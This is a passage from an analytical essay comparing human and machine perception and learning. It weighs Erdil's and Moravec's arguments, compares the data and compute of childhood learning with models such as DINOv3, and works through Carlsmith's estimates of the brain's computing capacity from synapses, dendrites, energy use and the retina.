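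Erdil also bases a forecasting rule on variation between people. Strong selection leaves little variation. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as a neighbour's, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. So if the best people are far better at a task than the median person with the same training, we should expect machines to take it over sooner. Erdil treats this as one signal among many, and there are obvious exceptions, such as adding single digits, which computers could do from the start.

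In December 2024, Erdil expected AI to automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, novel writing, music, digital art and much of high-level management relatively early. He expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be safe from automation for longer.

The forecast has done very well for mathematics and software. By December 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. There is less evidence on dexterous work. The robot that Chuang and colleagues built in 2025 failed to insert a toothbrush into a hole in at least three out of four attempts, but one research robot is weak evidence about a whole industry. Driving is an awkward case for Erdil because it depends heavily on perception, yet self-driving cars are already on the roads and, according to Narayanan, are much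 safer than human drivers. A car needs only steering, acceleration and braking, so the harder part of a plumber's job to automate may be the handwork rather than the perception.

A successful forecast also doesn't show that the evolutionary explanation is right, because other explanations lead to the same forecast. Narayanan suggests that AI improves quickly where it can get immediate and accurate feedback on millions of attempts, as in chess, and slowly where it can't, as in legal argument. Mathematics has proof checkers and software has automated tests, while a plumbing repair has to be tried on real pipes. Management would be a better test of the two ideas. It is a recent skill with slow and unreliable feedback, so Erdil's theory predicts that AI will master it early, while Narayanan's predicts that this will happen late. Narayanan has had a setback too. In January 2026, Narayanan wrote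 that scientific research was still very much unsolved for AI and that superhuman reasoning was a myth, which no longer looks right, at least in mathematics.

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, applied Erdil's theory to more than 19,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations. Three language models scored each task on how much people vary at it, how much training data exists, how much of the skill is hard to put into words, and whether the brain has better algorithms for it. Management, technology and science were the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction the least. These results agree with Erdil, but they restate the theory more than they test it, since the models scored descriptions of tasks and nobody measured whether machines could do them. Schaal acknowledges that the examples in the instructions may have influenced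 the scores. Pharmacy technicians were among the five most exposed occupations, apparently because the weakest of the three models gave high scores to almost any job with "technician" in its name.

### Do people and machines find different things hard?

If Moravec's paradox comes from a hand-picked list of tasks, as Narayanan argues, there may be nothing for evolution to explain. The forum post *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* makes the same criticism and says that how difficult a task is for people is mostly unrelated to how difficult it is for computers.

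One commenter on the post suggests that tasks may differ in difficulty along several scales, each covering many orders of magnitude, while the range from what people find easy to what they find very hard covers a factor of ten or less. A person can easily manipulate three symbols mentally but finds thirty very difficult, while both are trivial for a computer. Tasks of one kind could then rank in almost the same order of difficulty for people and computers, even though one is vastly better at all of them.

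Some recent results fit this idea. *Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compares how hard individual puzzles were for people and for three AI models, using arithmetic, mazes, rook placement, Minesweeper and sudoku. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, the average correlation with people was 0.59 for GPT, 0.62 for Gemini and 0.72 for Claude. Correlations between the models were no better, at 0.60 to 0.72. The results also varied widely by puzzle type. For people and GPT, the correlation was 0.85 on the rook puzzles but only 0.17 on sudoku, where the uncertainty was too large to rule out zero.

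*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on long tasks that people do on computers. It counts a task as hard for agents if five models average below 0.3 out of 1. By this measure, 76 per cent of the tasks expected to be hard for people were hard for agents, compared with 57 per cent of the medium ones and 44 per cent of the easy ones. This is the reverse of the popular version of Moravec's paradox. But 44 per cent is still a large share of the easy tasks, and the paper attributes the difficulty to the demands of perceiving and interacting with the screen, much as Moravec would have.

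*CogToM* (2026), a test of how well language models understand other minds, presents one of its results as an example of Moravec's paradox, but the result is poor evidence about low-level perception. On most kinds of question, the models' average accuracy was close to the rate at which two human experts agreed on the answer. On the "percept" questions, the experts always agreed, while the models scored below 30 per cent. These questions usually ask what another person can see or hear, so answering them takes reasoning about perception.

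None of these tests uses a fair sample of all tasks, and probably none could, because nobody has a list to sample from. They suggest that a task's difficulty for people is a useful guide within one kind of task, but a much poorer one when the task depends on perception.

### What the genome can store

Erdil argues that evolution could have stored a good way to learn a visual system in the genes, but not a finished visual system, because the genome is too small. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so storing the strength of each one in a single byte would take 100 trillion bytes. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, so it holds two bits, which gives a total of about 750 million bytes. Erdil gives 400 million, but even the larger figure is more than 100,000 times too small. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the shortfall at a factor of a million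 or more.

Erdil concludes that evolution selected the brain's layout, its learning methods and some basic instincts, and that each person acquires the rest during life. On this view, evolution didn't set the brain's connections the way training sets a network's parameters.

The sizes alone don't prove this much, however. They show that the genome can't list every connection, but a short rule can specify an enormous number of them. If a network applies the same 3 by 3 filter at a million positions in an image, nine numbers determine nine million connections. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, starts from the same shortfall and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks that most animal behaviour is innate, and that the genome contains a highly compressed version of the wiring, so animals are born with brains organised well enough to learn very fast. Shuvaev, Lachi and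 colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, give the example of spiders, which can build a web soon after birth. Researchers have built artificial versions of this process, in which a small network acts as the genome and generates the connections of a much larger one.

Human babies probably start with a lot of structure as well. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* reports on brain scans of two-month-olds looking at 36 pictures. Activity in the part of the cortex that processes objects already differed between categories. If they were awake for ten hours a day, these babies had only about 600 hours of visual experience. The scans can't separate what the babies were born with from what they learned in those hours. Erdil and Zador both allow for some innate structure and some learning, but they disagree about how far the wiring of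 an adult brain can be compressed. Zador's view seems more convincing for spiders, and Erdil's for people, who spend years learning and can master skills as recent as reading.

### The computation in a lifetime of learning

If people acquire most of their abilities after birth, the amount of computation they use to learn can be compared with the amount used to train a machine. Erdil multiplies the brain's estimated 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s by a billion seconds, or roughly the first 30 years of life, which gives 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

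This total covers everything the brain does in that time, including controlling the limbs and sleeping, so the part that went into learning to see must be smaller. At the same rates, the whole brain performs only 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP by a child's first birthday. However, the total omits the computation that went into evolving the brain's design. Similarly, the usual figures for AI cover the final training run but leave out the failed experiments before it.

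*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision model trained at Meta that is a good comparison for human perception. The model learned from photographs without labels, partly by producing matching descriptions for different crops of the same picture. The team started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, selected 1.7 billion that covered a wide range of subjects, and added some smaller collections. The largest network has 6.7 billion parameters. Training took a million steps, and each step used 4,096 images, which together were cut into 3.7 million patches.

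Training a network takes about six operations per parameter for each patch, two to process the patch and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. That gives 6 × 6.7 billion × 3.7 trillion, or about 1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The true figure is somewhat higher because a second copy of the network, the teacher, also processes images. The brain performs this many operations in six months at Erdil's highest rate and in 47 years at the lowest. This range is too wide to show whether people or machines need more computation to learn to see.

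The difference in data is clearer. The network processed about 4.1 billion images during training, counting repeats. People move their eyes about three times a second, so a child awake for ten hours a day would need more than a century to make that many eye movements. Most of them would land on the same few rooms and faces.

More data of the same kind doesn't always help much. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that training a model on 22 million videos instead of 2 million improved its average accuracy on six tests by only one percentage point.

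Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the language model Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its records to use more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, ten times the upper end of Erdil's range. Erdil infers that the brain must have better learning algorithms, since AI systems had already caught up in computation, had much more data, and still weren't superhuman overall. The brain's advantage doesn't extend to every task. A language model can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer questions about them, while a person reading 250 words per minute needs more than three hours. Erdil expects the brain's lead to be greatest in perception and movement, where natural selection was strongest.

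### Training on what a child sees

Training a machine on the input a child receives tests more directly whether the brain learns better. For *The BabyView dataset*, Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024) collected 868 hours of video from 31 families whose children, aged five months to three years, wore a helmet with a camera at home. They then trained DINOv2, the predecessor of Meta's model, from scratch on these recordings and on an older set from three other children.

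To test the network on ImageNet, the researchers froze it and trained only a simple classifier on top. The classifier named the right category for 53 per cent of the pictures. The same network design reached 78 per cent after training on ImageNet's own pictures, and 85 per cent after training on a larger curated collection. Training on video from cameras worn by adults gave 54 per cent, so the low score wasn't specific to children's video. Adding the second half of the BabyView recordings didn't improve the 53 per cent score.

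Long and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that the model would need more than 10 million hours of such video to match people. At ten waking hours a day, that is over 2,700 years. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates thousands of times beyond the data. ImageNet is also an odd test for a model of childhood because, as the team points out, toddlers couldn't name all its categories either.

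The learning method was part of the problem. *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (2024) used recordings from one child aged 6 to 31 months. Models trained on video recognised objects more accurately than models trained on still images from the same recordings. The video models used general-purpose methods and had little built-in knowledge of the world.

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, got much more out of the BabyView recordings by changing what the network had to learn. They gave it all of one frame and only 10 per cent of the patches in another, less than half a second later, and trained it to predict the rest. The first frame shows what things look like, so the network can use the few patches from the second mainly to work out how things have moved.

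Once the network was trained, the researchers could use it for other tasks without any labelled examples. To find the outline of a cup, they shifted one patch of the cup in the input and had the network predict what else would move. Whatever moved with the patch belonged to the same object. To judge which of two points was further away, they gave the network views from two cameras and measured how far each point shifted between the two views.

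Trained on the 868 hours, about three months of waking life, the model judged relative distance correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. Its tracking of points between frames of real video was competitive with that of programs trained on labelled examples. It outlined objects about as well as several such programs but slightly worse than SAM 2, the predecessor of SAM 3. It also scored close to 100 per cent on most parts of a test about what happens when a hand pushes or lifts something. Most of these results held up when the team used only 132 hours from one child, about 13 days of waking life, and even when the network went through the recordings once, roughly in the order the child had lived them.

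This conflicts with the poor results of Long and colleagues less than it may seem to. Aw and colleagues tested motion, distance and grouping, which babies learn early, rather than the names of a thousand categories. Their distance test was also easier in one respect, because the model had two views of each scene. The model can't follow an object that disappears for a while. The team also compared it with other programs rather than with children. Although the model needs little video, it may still need a lot of computation.

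The results suggest that as much experience as a child gets can be enough for much of low-level perception, given the right starting structure. The researchers supplied that structure, including the procedures for finding outlines and distances. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have supplied similar procedures to the brain, since they are short enough to fit into the genome. Their model is therefore a compromise between Erdil and Zador, with innate procedures and learned content.

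Children may also get better data than a head camera records, because they choose what to look at. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* used eye trackers to find where toddlers looked during play, and trained networks only on those parts of the scene. Twelve minutes of play were enough for a network to learn to recognise particular objects from different angles. Networks trained on what adults looked at did significantly worse. Toddlers look longer at the toys they are holding and often turn them, so they see the same toy from several angles in a row.

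People are also good at recognising objects in distorted pictures, and the amount of experience they have had doesn't seem to explain this. Networks have reached human levels mainly by training on datasets orders of magnitude larger than ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) asked whether people also owe their ability to long experience. They found that children, who have had far less experience, already resemble adults more than they resemble large networks.

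### One training run, many copies

Even if machines continue to learn less efficiently than people, this may have little effect on how much computing they need for perception. Eric Drexler, an Oxford researcher, has argued that a machine with 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s could match the brain's capacity. In response to comparisons of how much computing machines and people need for learning, he says that one training run can serve any number of copies. People can't copy a trained visual cortex. Children inherit only a genome, so each child has to learn to see.

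When DINOv3 is widely used, the computation spent on training it is soon small compared with the computation spent on running it. Processing one image of 256 by 256 pixels with the largest network takes about 3.4 trillion FLOP, so the training run used as much computation as processing 44 billion images. A camera recording 30 frames per second would take 46 years to deliver that many, but a million such cameras would take 24 minutes. After a few days at that rate, training would add less than 1 per cent to the computation per image. Siméoni and colleagues also used the large network to train smaller ones, one of which performs nearly as well on many tasks and needs much less computation to run.

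This works only as long as the copies all need the same ability. A household robot that has to learn the contents of one kitchen can't split that computation with a million others, and a child has an advantage there because she needs only a few examples. Copying also doesn't help with the first training run if the data for it don't exist. There are billions of photographs online, but far fewer recordings of what a plumber's hands feel.

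## Estimating the brain's capacity from its parts

The comparison between a childhood and a training run depended on Erdil's estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, which nobody can measure directly. The usual method is to count the brain's parts, estimate how often each is active, and decide how many operations a computer would need to reproduce what happens each time. Carlsmith made a detailed estimate this way after consulting more than 30 experts.

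Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do everything the brain can do, given the right software. This is different from counting operations inside the brain, since neurons don't add floating-point numbers. An estimate based on the brain's parts could be far above the minimum, because a better design might need much less computation.

### Counting spikes

Neurons signal each other with spikes, brief electrical pulses. A spike reaches the next neuron through a synapse and raises or lowers that neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. If the voltage gets high enough, the receiving neuron fires its own spike.

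The brain has about 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses in total. Carlsmith assumes that each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second on average. The simplest model uses one FLOP per spike, because the computer only has to add the strength of the synapse to the neuron's voltage. The higher estimate of 100 FLOP per spike covers the gradual opening and closing of channels at the synapse, for which one published estimate allows 40 FLOP, and includes a margin for processes that nobody has modelled well.

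The low end is therefore 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.1 × 1 = 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, and the high end is 10<sup>15</sup> × 1 × 100 = 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

Many older estimates assumed around 100 spikes per second, which would make both totals at least a hundred times larger. Carlsmith prefers a low rate mainly because spikes take energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the brain's energy supply can support an average of only 0.16 spikes per second in each neuron of the cortex, and that 1.8 per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Zheng and Meister's figure of a few spikes per second is higher, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90 per cent of neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent. Even if the energy argument is wrong, the rate is probably no more than about ten per second,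 which would raise the high end tenfold.

A more consequential assumption is that a synapse requires no computation until a spike arrives, but many brain simulations update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, that takes 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. Carlsmith regards most of this computation as avoidable. That seems right for a synapse whose strength stays fixed, because without a spike the update only adds zero. It is less clear for learning, since chemical changes at a synapse may continue between spikes.

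Carlsmith allows up to another 100 FLOP per spike for learning. Training DINOv3 took about three times as many operations per patch as running it, so a brain that learned similarly would fit easily within this allowance. But neuroscientists disagree about how the brain learns. Konrad Kording, for example, suggested to Carlsmith that the brain may adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses, and there are many more channels than synapses.

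The estimate adds nothing for slower chemical signals or for glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Glia take part in some signalling, but they are only about as numerous as neurons, and by one estimate each uses about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron.

### Deciding when a neuron fires

Synapses outnumber neurons by a factor of thousands, so the cost of working out whether each neuron fires might seem negligible. But while a program may need to update a synapse only once a second, it may have to update the neuron's voltage a thousand times in the same second. The cost then depends on how much detail the model of the neuron includes:

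| Model of a neuron | What it includes | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10<sup>11</sup> neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest artificial unit | The sum of the inputs, with negative totals set to zero, every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Izhikevich's model | Two equations, for the voltage and for a slower recovery process, every millisecond | 13,000 | about 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model | The flow of different ions through the cell membrane, every 0.1 milliseconds | 1.2 million | about 10<sup>17</sup> |
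| Deep network of Beniaguev and colleagues | The timing and position of inputs across the neuron's branches, every millisecond | 20 billion | about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

Izhikevich's model can reproduce patterns that simpler spiking models miss, such as a neuron firing more slowly as an input continues. Carlsmith considers the model a reasonable default and thinks a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron would be more than the brain's tasks require. The range for firing is then also 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Adding it to the range for synapses barely changes the total, because both are rough powers of ten.

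Carlsmith concludes that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed. These are judgements based on incomplete evidence, and some of the experts Carlsmith consulted were open to much higher numbers.

### How complicated is one neuron?

Most of the disagreement about those higher numbers concerns dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives its inputs. The Hodgkin-Huxley model in the table treats the cell as a single point, but real dendrites can produce spikes of their own. Inputs grouped on one branch can therefore have a different effect from the same inputs scattered over the cell.

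David Beniaguev and colleagues measured a neuron's complexity in 2020 by training artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed computer model of a neuron from the cortex. Predicting to the millisecond when the neuron would fire, given the spikes arriving at its 1,278 synapses, took a network with seven layers. When the team removed the effect of NMDA receptors, which respond more strongly if the surrounding branch is already active, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

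The seven-layer network has 9.2 million parameters, according to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*. Using each parameter for one multiplication and one addition every millisecond takes about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s, so simulating 100 billion neurons this way would take about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

That number depends heavily on the type of network. *Parallel functional architectures* points out that four layers predict the neuron nearly as well as seven. Removing three layers saves less than a fifth of the computation, because most of it takes place in the first layer, which processes the synapses. The paper's own four-layer network has 31 million parameters, mainly because it uses time steps of 0.2 milliseconds. If it runs at every step, it needs about 17 times as much computation as the original.

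A better-designed model needs far less computation. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) introduced an artificial neuron (ELM) whose internal memories fade at different rates. The ELM neuron matched the same detailed neuron with fewer than 10,000 parameters. At two operations per parameter every millisecond, a brain's worth of ELM neurons would need at most 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, a thousand times less than the figure in the table.

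If dendrites work as a modest number of separate units, the estimate is lower still. The 2025 review *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes simulations in which a human neuron could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat neuron. Carlsmith allows 11 FLOP for each dendritic unit, ten to transform its input and one to add the result to the total. Updating 25 units every millisecond for 100 billion neurons would take about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, still within the original range.

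There is now good evidence that dendrites do more than pass signals along. Scientific American's *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells' computing power* describes recordings from mice running through virtual environments, taken in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation. In a new environment, some dendrites began to represent the animal's location before the cell body did. When the researchers moved the reward within a familiar environment, some dendrites kept traces of the earlier activity after the cell body had adjusted. The experiment, published in July 2026, shows that dendritic branches can act independently in a living animal. It didn't measure how many operations a computer would need to imitate them, and imitating 25 independent branches would take little computation.

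Beniaguev's team had suggested a more demanding test, teaching a single neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Carlsmith wrote that success at tasks thought to require very large networks would be very strong evidence against simple models. Paul Christiano, an adviser on the project, doubted that a neuron could learn to read digits. *What can a neuron compute* (2026) reports a version of this test on a detailed model of a rat neuron. After training, the simulated neuron classified images and sounds much more accurately than simple artificial neurons. It also solved 10-bit parity, the task of deciding whether an odd number of ten inputs are on.

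This striking result doesn't support an estimate of 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. A single simple artificial unit can't solve parity, because switching any one input always reverses the answer, but a computer can solve it for ten inputs with only nine elementary operations. A neuron can therefore be far more capable than the simplest artificial unit without doing the equivalent of 20 billion operations per second. The study also used a simulated neuron, and training gave it synapse strengths and positions that a living neuron might never reach.

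Neurons may usually perform simpler computations than they are capable of. Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, analysed neurons from several brain regions and species. Models that used only each input's separate relationship with a neuron's activity, and not combinations of inputs, explained most of the variability in that activity. These models are equivalent to simple artificial neurons. It therefore seems unlikely that modelling every neuron requires a deep network, although the unexplained activity could still matter for some tasks.

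Human neurons may be harder to imitate than the rodent neurons in many of these studies. In *Dendritic morphology and synaptic nonlinearities enhance functional complexity in human cortical neurons*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2026) trained the same three-layer network on 24 neuron models and scored a model as more complex the worse the network predicted it. An earlier version, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, reports that human neurons were significantly more complex than rat neurons, mainly because of the size and branching of their dendrites and the properties of their NMDA receptors. But the score measures prediction error, so a neuron with twice the score doesn't necessarily need twice the FLOP/s.

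Complex neurons may also be a good use of limited resources. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) built networks from ELM neurons and varied their number and complexity. With a fixed number of parameters, the best networks used neurons of intermediate complexity. On a test of predicting text one character at a time, the best design had 512 neurons with 15 internal memories each. With four times as many parameters in the layer, the best design had 1,024 neurons with 25 memories each. They found a similar optimum when they limited FLOP instead of parameters.

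The newer work suggests that the simplest unit is too simple to represent many neurons in the cortex, which weakens the case for the bottom of Carlsmith's range. It also suggests that 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s is much too high. A range of 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s would fit the evidence on dendrites somewhat better, but this depends on how much of the dendrites' detail affects what the brain can do.

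### The visual cortex as an example

Suppose that the visual areas take up a quarter of the cortex, the middle of the range given earlier. The cortex makes up about 80 per cent of the brain's mass. If it also has 80 per cent of the synapses, the visual areas have 20 per cent of the brain's total. Taking 20 per cent of Carlsmith's range gives 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s for the visual areas.

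An H100 chip performs about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. It could match the computing capacity of 500 visual cortices at the low end of the range, but only a twentieth of one at the high end.

Counting neurons gives a smaller share, because about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum. The cortex has 10 to 20 billion neurons, so a quarter of it has around 4 billion, or 4 per cent of the brain's total. Computing when these neurons fire takes about 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s with Izhikevich's model. Taking 20 per cent of the whole brain's figure would give five times as much.

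In the tenth of a second it takes to recognise a picture, the visual cortex would have the equivalent of 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP available. SAM 3 uses 5.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per photograph, which is within this range, but a hundred times that amount would be too. The component count is therefore too imprecise to show whether SAM 3 is more or less efficient than the brain.

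### Counting a chip's transistors

Carlsmith tested the method by imagining someone applying it to a computer chip without knowing how the chip worked. Nvidia's V100 has about 20 billion transistors, and its clock ticks about a billion times per second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. The chip's real capacity is about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, so the estimate is about 200,000 times too high.

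The error comes from counting transistors. It takes many of them to multiply two numbers, and many others only store numbers or move them around. Someone who knew the design would instead count the 40,960 circuits that each do a multiplication and an addition per tick. At about 1.5 billion ticks per second, that gives 1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, which is almost exactly right.

Neuroscientists may be making the same mistake when they count synapses. Neurons are noisy, so the brain may average the activity of many of them to represent one quantity reliably. Carlsmith cites evidence that the activity of local networks with thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions. If ten numbers can describe such a network's activity, a computer may not need to imitate each neuron. But neurons are not transistors, so there is no reason to expect the brain estimate to be wrong by the same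 factor of 200,000.

Counting parts that are too large makes the estimate too low. Treating the whole V100 as one component that does one operation per tick would give 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP/s, which is 100,000 times too low. Treating a neuron as a single unit could cause a smaller underestimate if its dendrites do a lot of computation. Time steps that are too long can also make the estimate too low. Neurons in an owl's hearing system detect differences of less than ten microseconds in the arrival of a sound. If every neuron needed steps that short instead of one millisecond, the computation needed to work out when neurons fire would rise at least a hundredfold.

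A more basic problem is that a count of the parts doesn't show what they do. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their roughly 7,000 connections since 1986. Any phone has enough computing power for a model of that size, yet when Carlsmith was writing, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used standard neuroscience methods to study a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s. They could observe and change anything in it, but the methods didn't reveal how it processed information.

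### Energy

The brain runs on about 20 watts. If the cortex uses power in proportion to its mass, it takes about 16 watts, and the visual areas take 3 to 5.

Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, or 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation at full speed. The newer B200 uses about 0.4. If the brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, it uses 0.02 picojoules per operation and is 35 times as efficient as the H100. At 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s it would be 3,500 times as efficient, but at 10<sup>13</sup> the H100 would be about three times as efficient as the brain. Any claim that the brain is extraordinarily efficient per operation therefore depends on the component count used to estimate its FLOP/s.

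Comparing the energy needed for a task avoids this problem. SAM 3 takes 30 milliseconds per image on an H200, which also has a limit of 700 watts, so it uses up to 21 joules per image. The visual areas use 0.3 to 0.5 joules in a tenth of a second. By this measure, people use roughly 40 to 70 times less energy, and they also do better at the task. The comparison is still rough, because a tenth of a second is enough to recognise a cat but not to trace its outline, and the visual cortex is also doing other things, such as following movement.

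At 0.7 picojoules each, SAM 3's 5.6 trillion operations would take only about 4 joules if the chip ran at full speed, but SAM 3 uses less than a fifth of the chip's peak rate.

The chip uses some of its energy to move data, which takes more energy than calculating with it. A chip sends a bit by charging or discharging a wire, and longer wires take more energy. The circuits that multiply two numbers are tiny, but the numbers may come from memory a centimetre or more away. Reading one bit from the memory next to a data-centre chip takes roughly 4 picojoules, so fetching a 16-bit number takes about 64 picojoules, enough for 90 operations.

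Programs can reduce the amount of fetching by using each number many times after fetching it. SAM 3 applies the same parameters to all 5,184 patches of a photograph, so it can do more than 10,000 operations with each parameter it fetches. A language model answering one user has to fetch its parameters again for every token, and does only about two operations with each parameter per fetch. Companies therefore usually process many users' requests together.

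In the brain, a synapse both stores its strength and applies it, so the strength does not have to be fetched from elsewhere. Communication still takes a lot of energy. Lennie estimates that spikes use about 26 per cent of the cortex's energy, and that maintaining the voltages that keep neurons ready to fire uses another 28 per cent.

Physics also limits how much conventional computing the brain can do on 20 watts. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules, so 20 watts allows at most 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures per second. At 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second, that is only three or four erasures per operation. Ordinary digital circuits erase far more bits than that in a single multiplication, so the brain can't be performing that many such operations. The 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> figure can only be the amount of computing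 an inefficient program would need to imitate neurons.

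## Estimating the brain's capacity from the retina

Another way to estimate the brain's capacity is to find a part of the nervous system whose job a program can already do, count the program's operations, and scale up to the whole brain. This gives an estimate of useful work, which a count of the brain's parts does not. The retina is a convenient choice because it is a piece of the brain that sits in the eye, and biologists can keep it working in a dish, project any picture onto it, and record its output signals.

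### Moravec's calculation

Moravec made the best-known estimate of this kind. He counted one edge or motion detection per image for each of the retina's million ganglion cells, at ten images per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which puts the whole brain at 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second.

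The figure of 100 instructions came from experience with real programs. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, expected Moravec's numbers for robot vision to be accurate. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) lists what robots could do with computers of different speeds. They could follow a white line with 1 MIPS, follow a road with 100, and get a rough three-dimensional sense of their surroundings with 1,000. A computer with the retina's estimated capacity could therefore do the last of these tasks, which a retina can't, though with a coarser image.

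The other inputs are less certain. People can't tell separate images apart at more than about ten per second, but they can see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second, as Moravec acknowledged. Reading each of the eye's 100 million photoreceptors ten times per second would use up the whole budget, even at one instruction per reading. Moravec avoids this by starting from a video image with only a million points.

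He also left out much of what the retina does. It adapts to light levels that vary by a factor of about a billion over a day, although a spiking neuron can signal differences of only about 100 to 1. Some ganglion cells fire near the front edge of a moving object, which makes up for the slowness of the photoreceptors. Others respond to the missing flash when a regular series of flashes stops. The retina also helps suppress vision while the eyes jump between points and the image is blurred.

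These functions would require more computation, but probably not thousands of times more. Meister (2025) argues in *The Standard Model of the Retina* that one fairly simple model explains most of what the retina does. Bipolar cells, which sit between the photoreceptors and the ganglion cells, each take a weighted sum of the light in their area over a short period and pass it on only if it is high enough. A ganglion cell then adds up the signals from many bipolar cells and, in the full version of the model, subtracts signals from a set of inhibitory cells. With different weights, the same steps can detect a fine texture, an approaching object or movement in one direction, and they also account for the anticipation of motion.

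Modelling how the retina adapts to light takes some extra equations. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019), notes from the foundation that published Carlsmith's report, Meister says that a model with three variables gets this adaptation about 80 per cent right and that the rest of the circuit would probably take most of the computation. Even if all these functions raised the total to 1,000 instructions per detection, at 50 images per second, matching the retina would take only 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> instructions per second.

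### Networks that predict the retina's signals

Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the firing of individual ganglion cells, and these networks use far more computation. Maheswaranathan and colleagues described one in 2019, using recordings from the retinas of larval tiger salamanders. *Modeling Retinal Ganglion Cells with Neural Differential Equations* (Dobek, Jankowski and Krawiec, 2025) lists three recording sessions, with 9, 14 and 27 ganglion cells. In each session, the researchers showed the retina about an hour of black-and-white pictures of natural scenes, each 50 by 50 pixels. The pictures jittered slightly and jumped every second to imitate eye movements.

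The network has three layers. Every 10 milliseconds, it predicts each cell's firing rate from the last 40 frames, or 0.4 seconds. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus* (2020) gives the operation counts for the network, which Baccus helped design. The first layer has 8 sets of 36 by 36 units, and each unit covers 15 by 15 pixels in all 40 frames, or 9,000 values. Each value needs a multiplication and an addition, so the layer uses about 187 million FLOP for each prediction. The second layer uses about 10 million, and the third only about 11,000 for each ganglion cell. Running the network 100 times per second takes 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s.

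Almost all of the network's computation happens before the last layer, so predicting many cells takes little more computation than predicting one. A network that predicts ten cells uses 2 billion FLOP/s per cell. Baccus could easily imagine extending the network to 2,500 cells, one for every pixel of the input, which would reduce this to about 10<sup>7</sup> FLOP/s per cell. Carlsmith uses this lower figure to estimate that a million ganglion cells would need 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s. If each network could cover only ten cells, the total would be 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s.

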